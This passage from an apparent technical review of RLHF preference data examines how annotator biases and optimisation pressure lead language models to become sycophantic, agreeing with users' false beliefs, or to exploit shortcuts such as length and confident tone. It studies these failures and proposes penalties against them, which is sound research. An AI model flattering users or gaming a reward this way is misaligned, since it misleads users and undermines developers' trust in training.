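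This part of the theory covers annotator heuristics but not model shortcuts, because a reward model with unlimited data and no constraints on its scores does not need length or tone as a stand-in for quality.

The same argument applies to biases other than agreement, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture is stronger when people label answers to their own prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the argument to biases that come from raters' state while they work. Raters who share working conditions may be biased in the same direction, and quality checks that measure how often raters agree with one another would not detect this.

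### Repeated rounds

Developers sometimes collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers, fit a new reward model and train again. Suppose each round uses β = 5, starts from the previous round's policy and produces the same reward gap of 0.2. Each round then multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by e, or about 2.7. The figures below are again illustrative.

| Rounds completed | Share of answers with the feature | Random pairs in which only one answer has it |
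|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | 9% |

Three rounds at β = 5 have the same effect as one round at β = 15, so moderate pressure in each round can add up to strong pressure overall. This happens only if the penalty in each round measures distance from the previous round's policy. If the penalty always measured distance from the original model and the reward stayed the same, the ideal share would remain at 73%.

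The last column shows one reason the growth can stop. Labels provide evidence about a feature only when one answer has it and the other doesn't. From 10,000 comparisons, developers would get 5,000 such pairs before the first round and about 900 after the third. Once both answers in every pair have the feature, new labels provide no evidence about it. A reward model trained only on those labels might stop rewarding the feature, but the labels wouldn't train the policy to use it less, so it would stay at its current level.

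Annotators might also become irritated by a compliment that seemed friendly in half of all answers once it appears in every answer. The reward gap could then shrink or turn negative, if the policy still produced some answers without compliments for annotators to compare.

Length can behave differently, because two long answers still differ in length. Suppose the reward rises by 0.2 for every 100 words, and the starting model's answer lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 words. Each round at β = 5 then adds 100 words to the average answer and leaves the spread unchanged. The labels still reflect differences in length in every round, so growth stops only when annotators lose patience, the quality of the answers suffers, or developers intervene. Singhal and colleagues measured growth in length during real training, which is less regular than this example.

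### Rare answers with extreme scores

The average reward gap predicts the direction of change only when optimisation pressure is weak. As β grows, e^(β·r) gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptional answers can outweigh all the others.

Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Answers that agree with the user score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 5, perhaps because of an especially warm and confident tone. Corrections score 0.95 higher on average, so a developer who checked only the averages would see nothing wrong. If the starting model agrees with the user half the time, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 agrees 40% of the time. At β = 2 it agrees 97% of the time, almost always with the kind of answer that scores 5.

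Shapira and colleagues' own example reverses the two groups, so corrections are rare but score very high. Weak pressure then increases agreement, and strong pressure removes it. Either way, a small test at low pressure could mislead developers about what a full training run will do. The example depends on the policy being able to find the rare answers. Best-of-4 would usually miss them, since four samples contain one only about 2% of the time.

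### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using prompts from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

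For each prompt, they had a language model write 128 answers. They instructed it to support the user's view in 64 of them, and to put accuracy first and correct the user in the other 64. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar across the three reward models regardless of size.

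So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, similarly interprets the work to mean that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparison data, and that RLHF doesn't amplify it uniformly.

The researchers next split the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the share of selected answers that agreed with the user rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The gap therefore predicted the direction of change for a model whose answers were not used to measure it, although the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers.

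Shapira and colleagues also compared that second model with an existing version of it trained with PPO, and the PPO version was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. This can happen even when most prompts favour correction, because the overall change also depends on how large the gaps are and how close the model's starting rate of agreement is to 50%. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 2% of the time on 65% of prompts, where the gap is −0.5, and half the time on the rest, where the gap is +0.2. At β = 5, overall agreement rises from 19% to 26%, because agreement was already so rare on the first group that its fall there is smaller than the rise on the second. The comparison involved only one pair of models, so it can't show whether this explains the result.

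The 30 to 40% figure has other limits. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may differ in tone, confidence and length. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style, and they didn't control for length or strength of sentiment. They also didn't examine the labels used to train the three reward models. A positive gap could therefore come either from annotators who preferred agreement or from a reward model that relied on a confident tone.

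Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tracked how a biased reward affected a model during training. They trained the small language model Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. Another language model acted as judge and assigned the rewards using a grading rubric, so annotators' labels did not directly influence them. The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they were likely to make the judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, one rubric emphasised it and another emphasised its opposite.

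After 10 training steps, the emphasised rubrics produced 0.34 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than their opposites. The difference grew to 1.07 points by step 250, 1.66 by step 500 and 2.95 by step 1,000, when the two rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. This fits the prediction that longer optimisation increases the effect of a biased reward. But even with rubrics chosen to produce it, the difference was small after 1,000 steps, and far smaller than the near-total shifts the ideal formula allows.

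### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They require that, on prompts containing a false belief, the trained policy agrees with the user no more often than the starting model did. Among all the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can in principle obtain it by training on

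r(answer) − λ · A(answer)

where A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀))

with m₁ now the average of e^(β·r) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average among corrections. The penalty cancels the factor by which training would have multiplied the odds of agreement. When two groups of scores differ only by a shift of 0.2, λ is 0.2 at every β. In the example with rare warm answers it is zero at β = 0.5 and 1.7 at β = 2, so developers who change the optimisation pressure would have to calculate it again.

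Where the reward already favours correction at the chosen β, the penalty λ is zero and training can keep reducing agreement. Elsewhere, the penalty holds agreement at its starting level, so if the starting model endorsed a false belief 40% of the time, the corrected policy will too. The penalty also lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so training still shifts probability from the other agreeing answers to the highest-scoring ones.

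Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief. This version limits only average agreement, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

An earlier experiment supports the general approach. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations to recognise sycophantic answers, then subtracted its output from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems and told it that the user liked or disliked each one. They used best-of-N selection up to N = 32. As N grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the penalised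 reward. But they set the size of the penalty by a rule of thumb and did not train a policy on the penalised reward.

Either method needs a reliable way to detect unwanted agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse it through what it leaves out. The detector must also distinguish false beliefs from true ones, because a model should agree with a user who is right. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the signal for agreement from the activations of five reward models. They could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or introducing other drawbacks.

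Optimisation makes a detector's mistakes more serious. Suppose half the starting model's answers agree with a false belief, the reward gap is 0.2, and the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten but makes no other errors. With a penalty of λ = 0.2, the ideal policy would agree 62% of the time at β = 10 and 86% at β = 20, compared with 50% at either value if the detector were perfect. Missed answers would make up a little under half of the agreeing answers at β = 10 and most of them at β = 20.

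Shapira and colleagues prove that their correction changes the ideal RLHF policy as little as the condition allows. They did not train a policy with it, so they leave open how much of RLHF's benefit it would preserve in practice compared with simpler penalties.

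## What studies of annotators find

The calculations so far started from assumed biases, such as a 55% preference for the longer of two equally good answers. To measure a real bias, researchers need the labels and either an independent check of the same answers or a second judgment from the same annotator or someone else.

### Errors behind a confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether people overlook mistakes in confident answers. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions that changed the style. Paid participants recruited through the website Prolific marked the answers that contained factual errors. The researchers checked about 60 answers per style themselves.

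| Style the model was told to use | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about a third as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the researchers found about twice as many. The complexity of the language made little difference to how many errors crowdworkers reported.

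The instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. They also included many more refusals, which the figures above exclude. The comparison therefore depends on the researchers' own checks, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased. With about 60 answers per style, the measured error rates have standard errors of around 5 percentage points, so the true difference between cautious and assertive answers may be smaller than the measured one. But chance is very unlikely to explain the 22-point gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers.

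The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so they typically had less than three minutes to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues didn't vary the time available or the workers' expertise, so they can't show how much more time or expertise would have helped. Little evidence exists on working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* includes a plan for testing whether stress shifts people's preferences, but no measurements, and most public evidence of strain among annotation workers comes from content moderation.

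In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to mark errors in 900 answers and another to rate the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters may have cared less about accuracy or not noticed the errors. The first group probably missed many factual errors, so the method also understates the effect of accuracy on ratings.

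A general impression of an answer can also affect judgments about its details. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated the mismatched answer below the other one more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading. They also reported more factual errors and internal contradictions in the mismatched answers, although neither fault depends on the prompt.

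Raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Labels can't reveal this pattern if annotators never see a very long answer. Assertive answers also got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.68, but the researchers couldn't tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers came across as more assertive.

### Asking the same person twice

Some annotators change their minds about which answer is better, while those who rely on a shared rule of thumb may give the same wrong answer every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called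 that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

A 68% repeat rate would result if people picked their usual favourite 80% of the time on each occasion, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The Bradley-Terry model includes random variation of this kind, so the repeat rate alone doesn't show that the labels are biased. The sample was also small, and the 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has a standard error of about 11 points.

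Random variation is more worrying if the person had no preference to begin with. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types:

- A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no real opinion but has to enter something.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change when something else stands out.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or its execution, such as a misunderstood question or an unread answer.
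- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values and tends to stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

They suggest giving full weight in training only to genuine preferences. They would discard or downweight non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the task or screen annotators when artefacts appear.

To find examples, they searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They looked for annotators who had scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer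 about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for their inconsistency. The researchers also classified the cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They couldn't for greetings and thanks, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes.

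Estimates of how often annotators are inconsistent vary widely. In PRISM, the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs of near-duplicate items. The figure was about 55% in a robustness check on a much wider pool of similar prompts. Neither figure is an error rate for preference labels, because scores can shift without changing which of two answers a person prefers.

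In the second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (2026), US-based annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. Annotators rated the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt clearly more harmful, but 8% of the time annotators rated it more than 15 points lower. The test covered only seven pairs, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent or more harmful.

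### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether removing inconsistent annotators would change the majority's verdict on a prompt. The PluriHarms annotators had not rated the same prompts twice, so the researchers used an indirect measure. They grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in a random group of prompts

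A value near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across prompts in general. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five, removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists 17 reversals when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does, but the researchers don't explain how those counts relate to the percentage.

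The measure has a more serious weakness, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. An annotator who gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm will look more consistent than one who rates a question about warning signs low and a request for methods high. The filter could therefore remove people who make careful distinctions, which might also be why the remaining annotators seem stricter.

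The 18.6% figure shows that verdicts on contested questions of harm depend on which annotators vote. It doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether training a reward model on them would improve it. The annotators also rated prompts, many about sensitive subjects, whereas most preference labels compare two answers. People may have much steadier views about which of two explanations of boiling water is more helpful.

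Developers could measure annotators' consistency by repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator and estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Screening annotators in advance is unlikely to work as well, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency in their data.

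### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators who disagree about a pair of responses may both have good reasons. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, traces disagreement to the material (such as ambiguous wording), the task (such as a confusing interface) and the annotators themselves (such as personal taste). These sources can interact, as when people from different groups read the same ambiguous sentence differently. The survey separates variation that follows a pattern from random variation, because a model can learn only the pattern.

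In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets that kept every annotator's label. In MultiPref, four people compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people gave each answer in 12,000 pairs a score from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the difference between scores. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where people had at most a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

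The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and listed possible causes, often more than one per pair. They cited differences in length for 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. They cited formatting for 20% and 32%, an ambiguous prompt for 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers for 14% and 24%. These causes are the researchers' interpretations, since they didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. When the researchers classified the same pairs, they agreed only moderately.

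Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than mistakes. Annotators therefore may not all share the same rule about length. If they choose the longer answer 55% of the time overall, everyone could lean slightly towards longer answers, or 55% of people could always want more detail and 45% never want it. Separate assistants with different styles would help only in the second case.

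### What a majority vote does to disagreement

Developers who collect several labels for a pair often keep only the majority's choice. This removes many random mistakes but strengthens any preference that annotators share. Suppose each annotator independently has a 55% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers:

| Label that developers keep | Chance that the longer answer wins | Reward gap that fits the labels |
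|---|---|---|
| One annotator's choice | 55.0% | 0.20 |
| Majority of three | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| Majority of five | 59.3% | 0.38 |

A majority vote among five annotators nearly doubles the reward gap before the policy is trained. The vote would have strengthened a preference for the better answer in the same way if each annotator had chosen it 55% of the time, so majority voting helps or harms depending on what most annotators respond to.

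Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with models trained on every annotator's label. On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority, the majority-label model gave the answer it favoured a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. On pairs that most people had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. Majority labels made the reward model more confident even when most annotators had no preference.

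Training on every label reduced this confidence, but it didn't help the reward model recognise disputed pairs. Zhang and colleagues tried to identify those pairs by their small score gaps. They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen disputed pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one. On MultiPref, the majority-label model scored 0.458 and the all-label model scored 0.438, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even a perfect score gap would not reliably identify disputed pairs, because it is zero both when annotators agree that two responses are equally good and when they split evenly over which is better.

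### Recording the strength and spread of preferences

A distributional reward model avoids that ambiguity by predicting a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues represented the range as a bell curve, where the mean is how good people thought the answer was and the width is how much they disagreed. They trained the model on all the labels, including ties and strength of preference. A reward difference below 0.5 corresponded to a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 to a slight preference, and anything larger to a strong preference.

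| Reward model | Correct predictions, MultiPref | AUROC for disputes, MultiPref | Correct predictions, HelpSteer2 | AUROC for disputes, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Bell curve, all labels with strength | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |

The extra information barely changed how often the model correctly predicted an annotator's choice. It made disputed pairs easier to detect, but detection was still far from reliable. A version that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2 detected disputed pairs somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.648, but predicted choices slightly less accurately, at 65.9%.

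Siththaranjan and colleagues' earlier distributional method also predicts a mean and a width, but it learns only from which answer won. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it predicted 53.3% of choices on MultiPref and 57.4% on HelpSteer2, and it was worse at finding disputes than the newer bell-curve model. Some of the newer model's advantage may come from using ties and preference strength, but the two methods also differ in their loss functions and in how they treat similar answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much the richer labels help.

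Collecting several labels per pair multiplies the cost of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues argue that a distributional model, once trained, can flag pairs in new data that annotators are likely to disagree on, and that this costs much less than asking several people about every pair. Developers could remove the flagged pairs or handle them separately.

Asking annotators how strongly they prefer an answer adds little work, but filtering by strength can discard much of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found slight preferences too unstable for testing its reward model, so it kept only the 291 of 821 judgments in which people called one answer much better. Its model predicted 72.8% of these clear preferences for people it had not trained on, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. But the judge had no training on the participants' labels, and the paper doesn't compare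 its model with one trained on all 821 judgments, so the result provides little evidence about whether the filter was worth the lost data.

### Scoring qualities separately

Developers could also ask annotators to score accuracy, relevance and other qualities separately, which would show whether an answer won on accuracy or on style if annotators checked each quality. Without that checking, a separate score can reflect the same shortcut as the overall choice. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, answered a separate question about factual errors and still missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

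*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared people who scored outputs separately against a rubric with people who chose between outputs. The researchers had constructed the outputs to differ in quality, so they could see which method recovered the intended order. Direct comparisons did better, and their advantage was similar for annotators with different amounts of experience. They were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for the rubric.

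However, the better outputs in that study were usually longer. The researchers estimate, under one assumption, that length is associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. People may have chosen outputs because they were longer, which would have helped them on this test but hurt them on one where padding was common. Alternatively, the better outputs may have needed the extra words. The researchers note that the data can't separate these two explanations.

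Checking for specific faults may improve the overall judgment that follows. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first looked for errors gave overall scores that tracked almost every kind of error more closely than those of people who only rated quality, though the checking task paid twice as much per pair. A developer's checklist therefore also influences what annotators prefer. If it includes accuracy but leaves out kindness, their overall scores will probably depend more on accuracy than they otherwise would.

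### Whether written reasons can be trusted

People are often wrong about why they chose something, so a written explanation may not supply what a one-bit label leaves out. In an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences in quality that didn't exist, and nobody mentioned position.

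In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a similar test on RLHF annotation. Fifty people from Prolific read pairs of chatbot answers, chose the better one and then explained their choice on a separate page. In four of each person's trials, that page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their selection. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

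One participant preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer in its place, which wrongly called Lucifer himself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. When participants didn't notice a swap, their explanations were about as long as those for answers they had actually chosen, and took about as long to write.

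The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for either answer, so the reason they give is weak evidence of what led to their choice. An annotator may be influenced by length without knowing it. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The explanation page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the text of the other to notice a swap. Some explanations fitted the answer the person had really chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including a few who described them afterwards without having objected at the time. Others may have noticed and not objected. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the answers, and the database keeps the original choice.

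Annotators' reasons can still be useful as information about the text they judged, even if they thought of those reasons only after choosing. If an annotator writes that a draft email reveals a colleague's illness, for example, anyone can read the email and check whether it does.

### Keeping annotations in view

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used annotations in this way to train AI agents, assistants that can search a user's files and send messages. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of proposed actions, such as emails an agent might send. Annotators recorded which action they preferred, whether each one leaked private information or left out something relevant, and why. They also described what was leaked or omitted, which serves much the same purpose as highlighting a passage. They had to submit these judgments before seeing an AI-written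 list of the differences between the two actions, and could then revise them.

The researchers turned the annotations into a reward in two ways. In the first, a language model with no additional training compared new answers after being given the human annotations of two earlier answers to the same prompt. In the second, they trained a reward model on all the annotations, and it compared new answers without any annotations as input. This reward model predicted people's preferences on held-out pairs with 77% to 83% accuracy, depending on the language model they started from.

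They then trained three small language models with each reward and measured how many of their answers neither leaked private information nor omitted anything relevant:

| Model | Before training | Trained reward model | Judge that reads annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge that read the annotations gave better results for all three models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading them, because the trained reward model had learned from preferences and leak labels without the written reasons or the omission labels. Policies trained on that reward model left out relevant information in 59% to 62% of answers, compared with 49% to 52% for the other policies, though two of the three leaked less often than the policies trained with the judge. A trained reward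 model that had learned about omissions might have closed much of the gap.

The evaluation may also have favoured the winning method. Two other language models judged whether each answer leaked or omitted something, and they read human annotations too. To justify this, Tamber and colleagues compared such judges with their own careful labels for 60 answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On leaks, judges without annotations scored 0.45 on average, judges that could read annotations of the other answer in the pair scored 0.54, and the majority vote of the human annotators scored 0.62. For omissions, the figures were 0.29, 0.37 and 0.39. People's comments on one answer therefore helped the judges assess another answer to the same prompt, but the researchers didn't test how much of this help came from the written reasons and how much from the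 labels.

Unlike a trained reward model, the judge needs human annotations for every training prompt, which limits where developers can use its reward. Tamber and colleagues collected at least two annotations for each pair.

The judge can also reproduce annotators' rationalisations. The annotator who chose the long Everest answer for its length might have written that it was more thorough, and a judge given her comment could reward padding in new answers to the same question. Tamber and colleagues instruct their judge to treat the annotations as guidance rather than as the truth, but this would help only if the judge checked her claim against the answer itself.

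## Which features win comparisons in preference datasets

Annotators often can't say why they chose an answer, but thousands of their choices together show which kinds of answer tend to win. To find out, researchers describe the two answers in each pair by a list of features, such as which is friendlier or more accurate, and estimate how much each feature changes the chance of winning. The usual method is logistic regression:

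P(A beats B) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …)

Each x compares the answers on one feature. It is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are about equal. Fitting the regression finds the weights w that best predict the recorded choices. The result is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of named features instead of the output of a neural network. A weight of 0.2 means that an answer with more of that feature wins 55% of the time against an answer that matches it on every other listed feature.

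In the Everest pair, the long answer might be more informative and friendlier than the short one, but less accurate and less concise. If the weights were 0.2 for informativeness, 0.1 for friendliness, 0.2 for accuracy and 0.05 for concision, the sum for the long answer would be 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05, and it would win 51% of the time. Researchers can learn almost nothing about any single weight from one such choice, but with thousands of varied pairs they can estimate each weight separately.

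### Anthropic's helpfulness data

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied this method to 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They had Claude 2 suggest features, then merged those that meant the same thing. For every pair, they asked GPT-4 which answer was more truthful, more polite, better written, and so on. GPT-4 could also reply that the two were about equal.

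Two of the questions were about agreement with the user's views, one for stated views and one for implied views. The regression couldn't reliably separate their weights, so the researchers report a combined effect, which leaves 23 features. None of these is a word count, and the closest are how concise, informative and thorough an answer is.

The fitted regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in 1,000 held-out pairs, and a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%. A short list of named qualities therefore predicts these choices about as well as a large network does. The network may rely on different qualities, since two models can be equally accurate for different reasons. The regression also depends on a large network for its inputs, because GPT-4 compared both full answers to label which was more relevant or more logical.

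No single feature dominated. Having more of any one feature changed the chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest predictors, and more truthful answers also won more often. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without a sixth of the data, or with one of the features hidden, matching the user's views stayed near the top, though an authoritative tone sometimes ranked higher. The preference for an authoritative tone is also a concern, because Hosking's crowdworkers overlooked most of the errors in assertive answers.

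These weights reflect the preferences of a particular group of people. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data when the company chose whom to keep working with. Anthropic picked them mainly for the quality of their writing and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time.

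### When agreement is the right answer

A positive weight on agreement doesn't prove that annotators reward flattery, because users are often right. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate answer 60% of the time, and that when only one answer agrees with the user, the user is right in 80% of cases. If GPT-4's labels captured every difference in accuracy, the regression would attribute the annotators' choices entirely to truthfulness. But in pairs where GPT-4 mistakenly labels the two answers equally truthful, the agreeing answer wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time, and the regression attributes those wins to agreement.

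Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling. Careless labelling is therefore an unlikely explanation, although both models could miss the same errors. The regression also gives agreement with the user the same weight in every pair, whether the user is wrong about a boiling point or right that the first draft of a poem was better.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore judged whether each claim deserved agreement. They drew up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim:

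- HH-RLHF supplied 18,060 pairs.
- Chatbot Arena, a public website where people question two AI models at once and vote for the better answer, supplied 12,759.
- Community Alignment supplied 10,964 choices among four answers, which the researchers split into 32,891 pairs. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, describe how they collected this dataset from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

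A language model labelled each claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other types. It also rated each answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale, from a strong challenge to an explicit endorsement. The table shows how the preferred answer compared with the rejected one.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
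| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap is the second column minus the fourth, so many ties make it small even if people have a clear preference when the answers differ. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Unlike Sharma's regression, this comparison doesn't hold other qualities constant, so the more agreeable answers may also have been clearer or more complete.

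The gaps depended heavily on what the user had claimed:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

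In HH-RLHF, people preferred agreement much more when a claim was valid than when it was an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was largest on invalid moral claims. When a wrong answer could do more harm, this preference was stronger in Chatbot Arena, rising from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, but weaker in HH-RLHF, where it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

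Some of these differences may be due to chance. The results include any category with more than 100 comparisons, and with 100 comparisons, half of them ties, a gap has a standard error of about 7 points. Community Alignment's −2.3 could therefore easily be a small positive preference. Among its American annotators, the gap was +10.1 on invalid factual claims and +3.4 on valid ones. The +10.1 figure is based on only 375 comparisons from 125 choices, but it does not support the idea that this dataset consistently penalises agreement with false claims.

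### What is left of the flattery explanation

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and models learn flattery from them. They also counted answers that endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The share was higher among preferred answers than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

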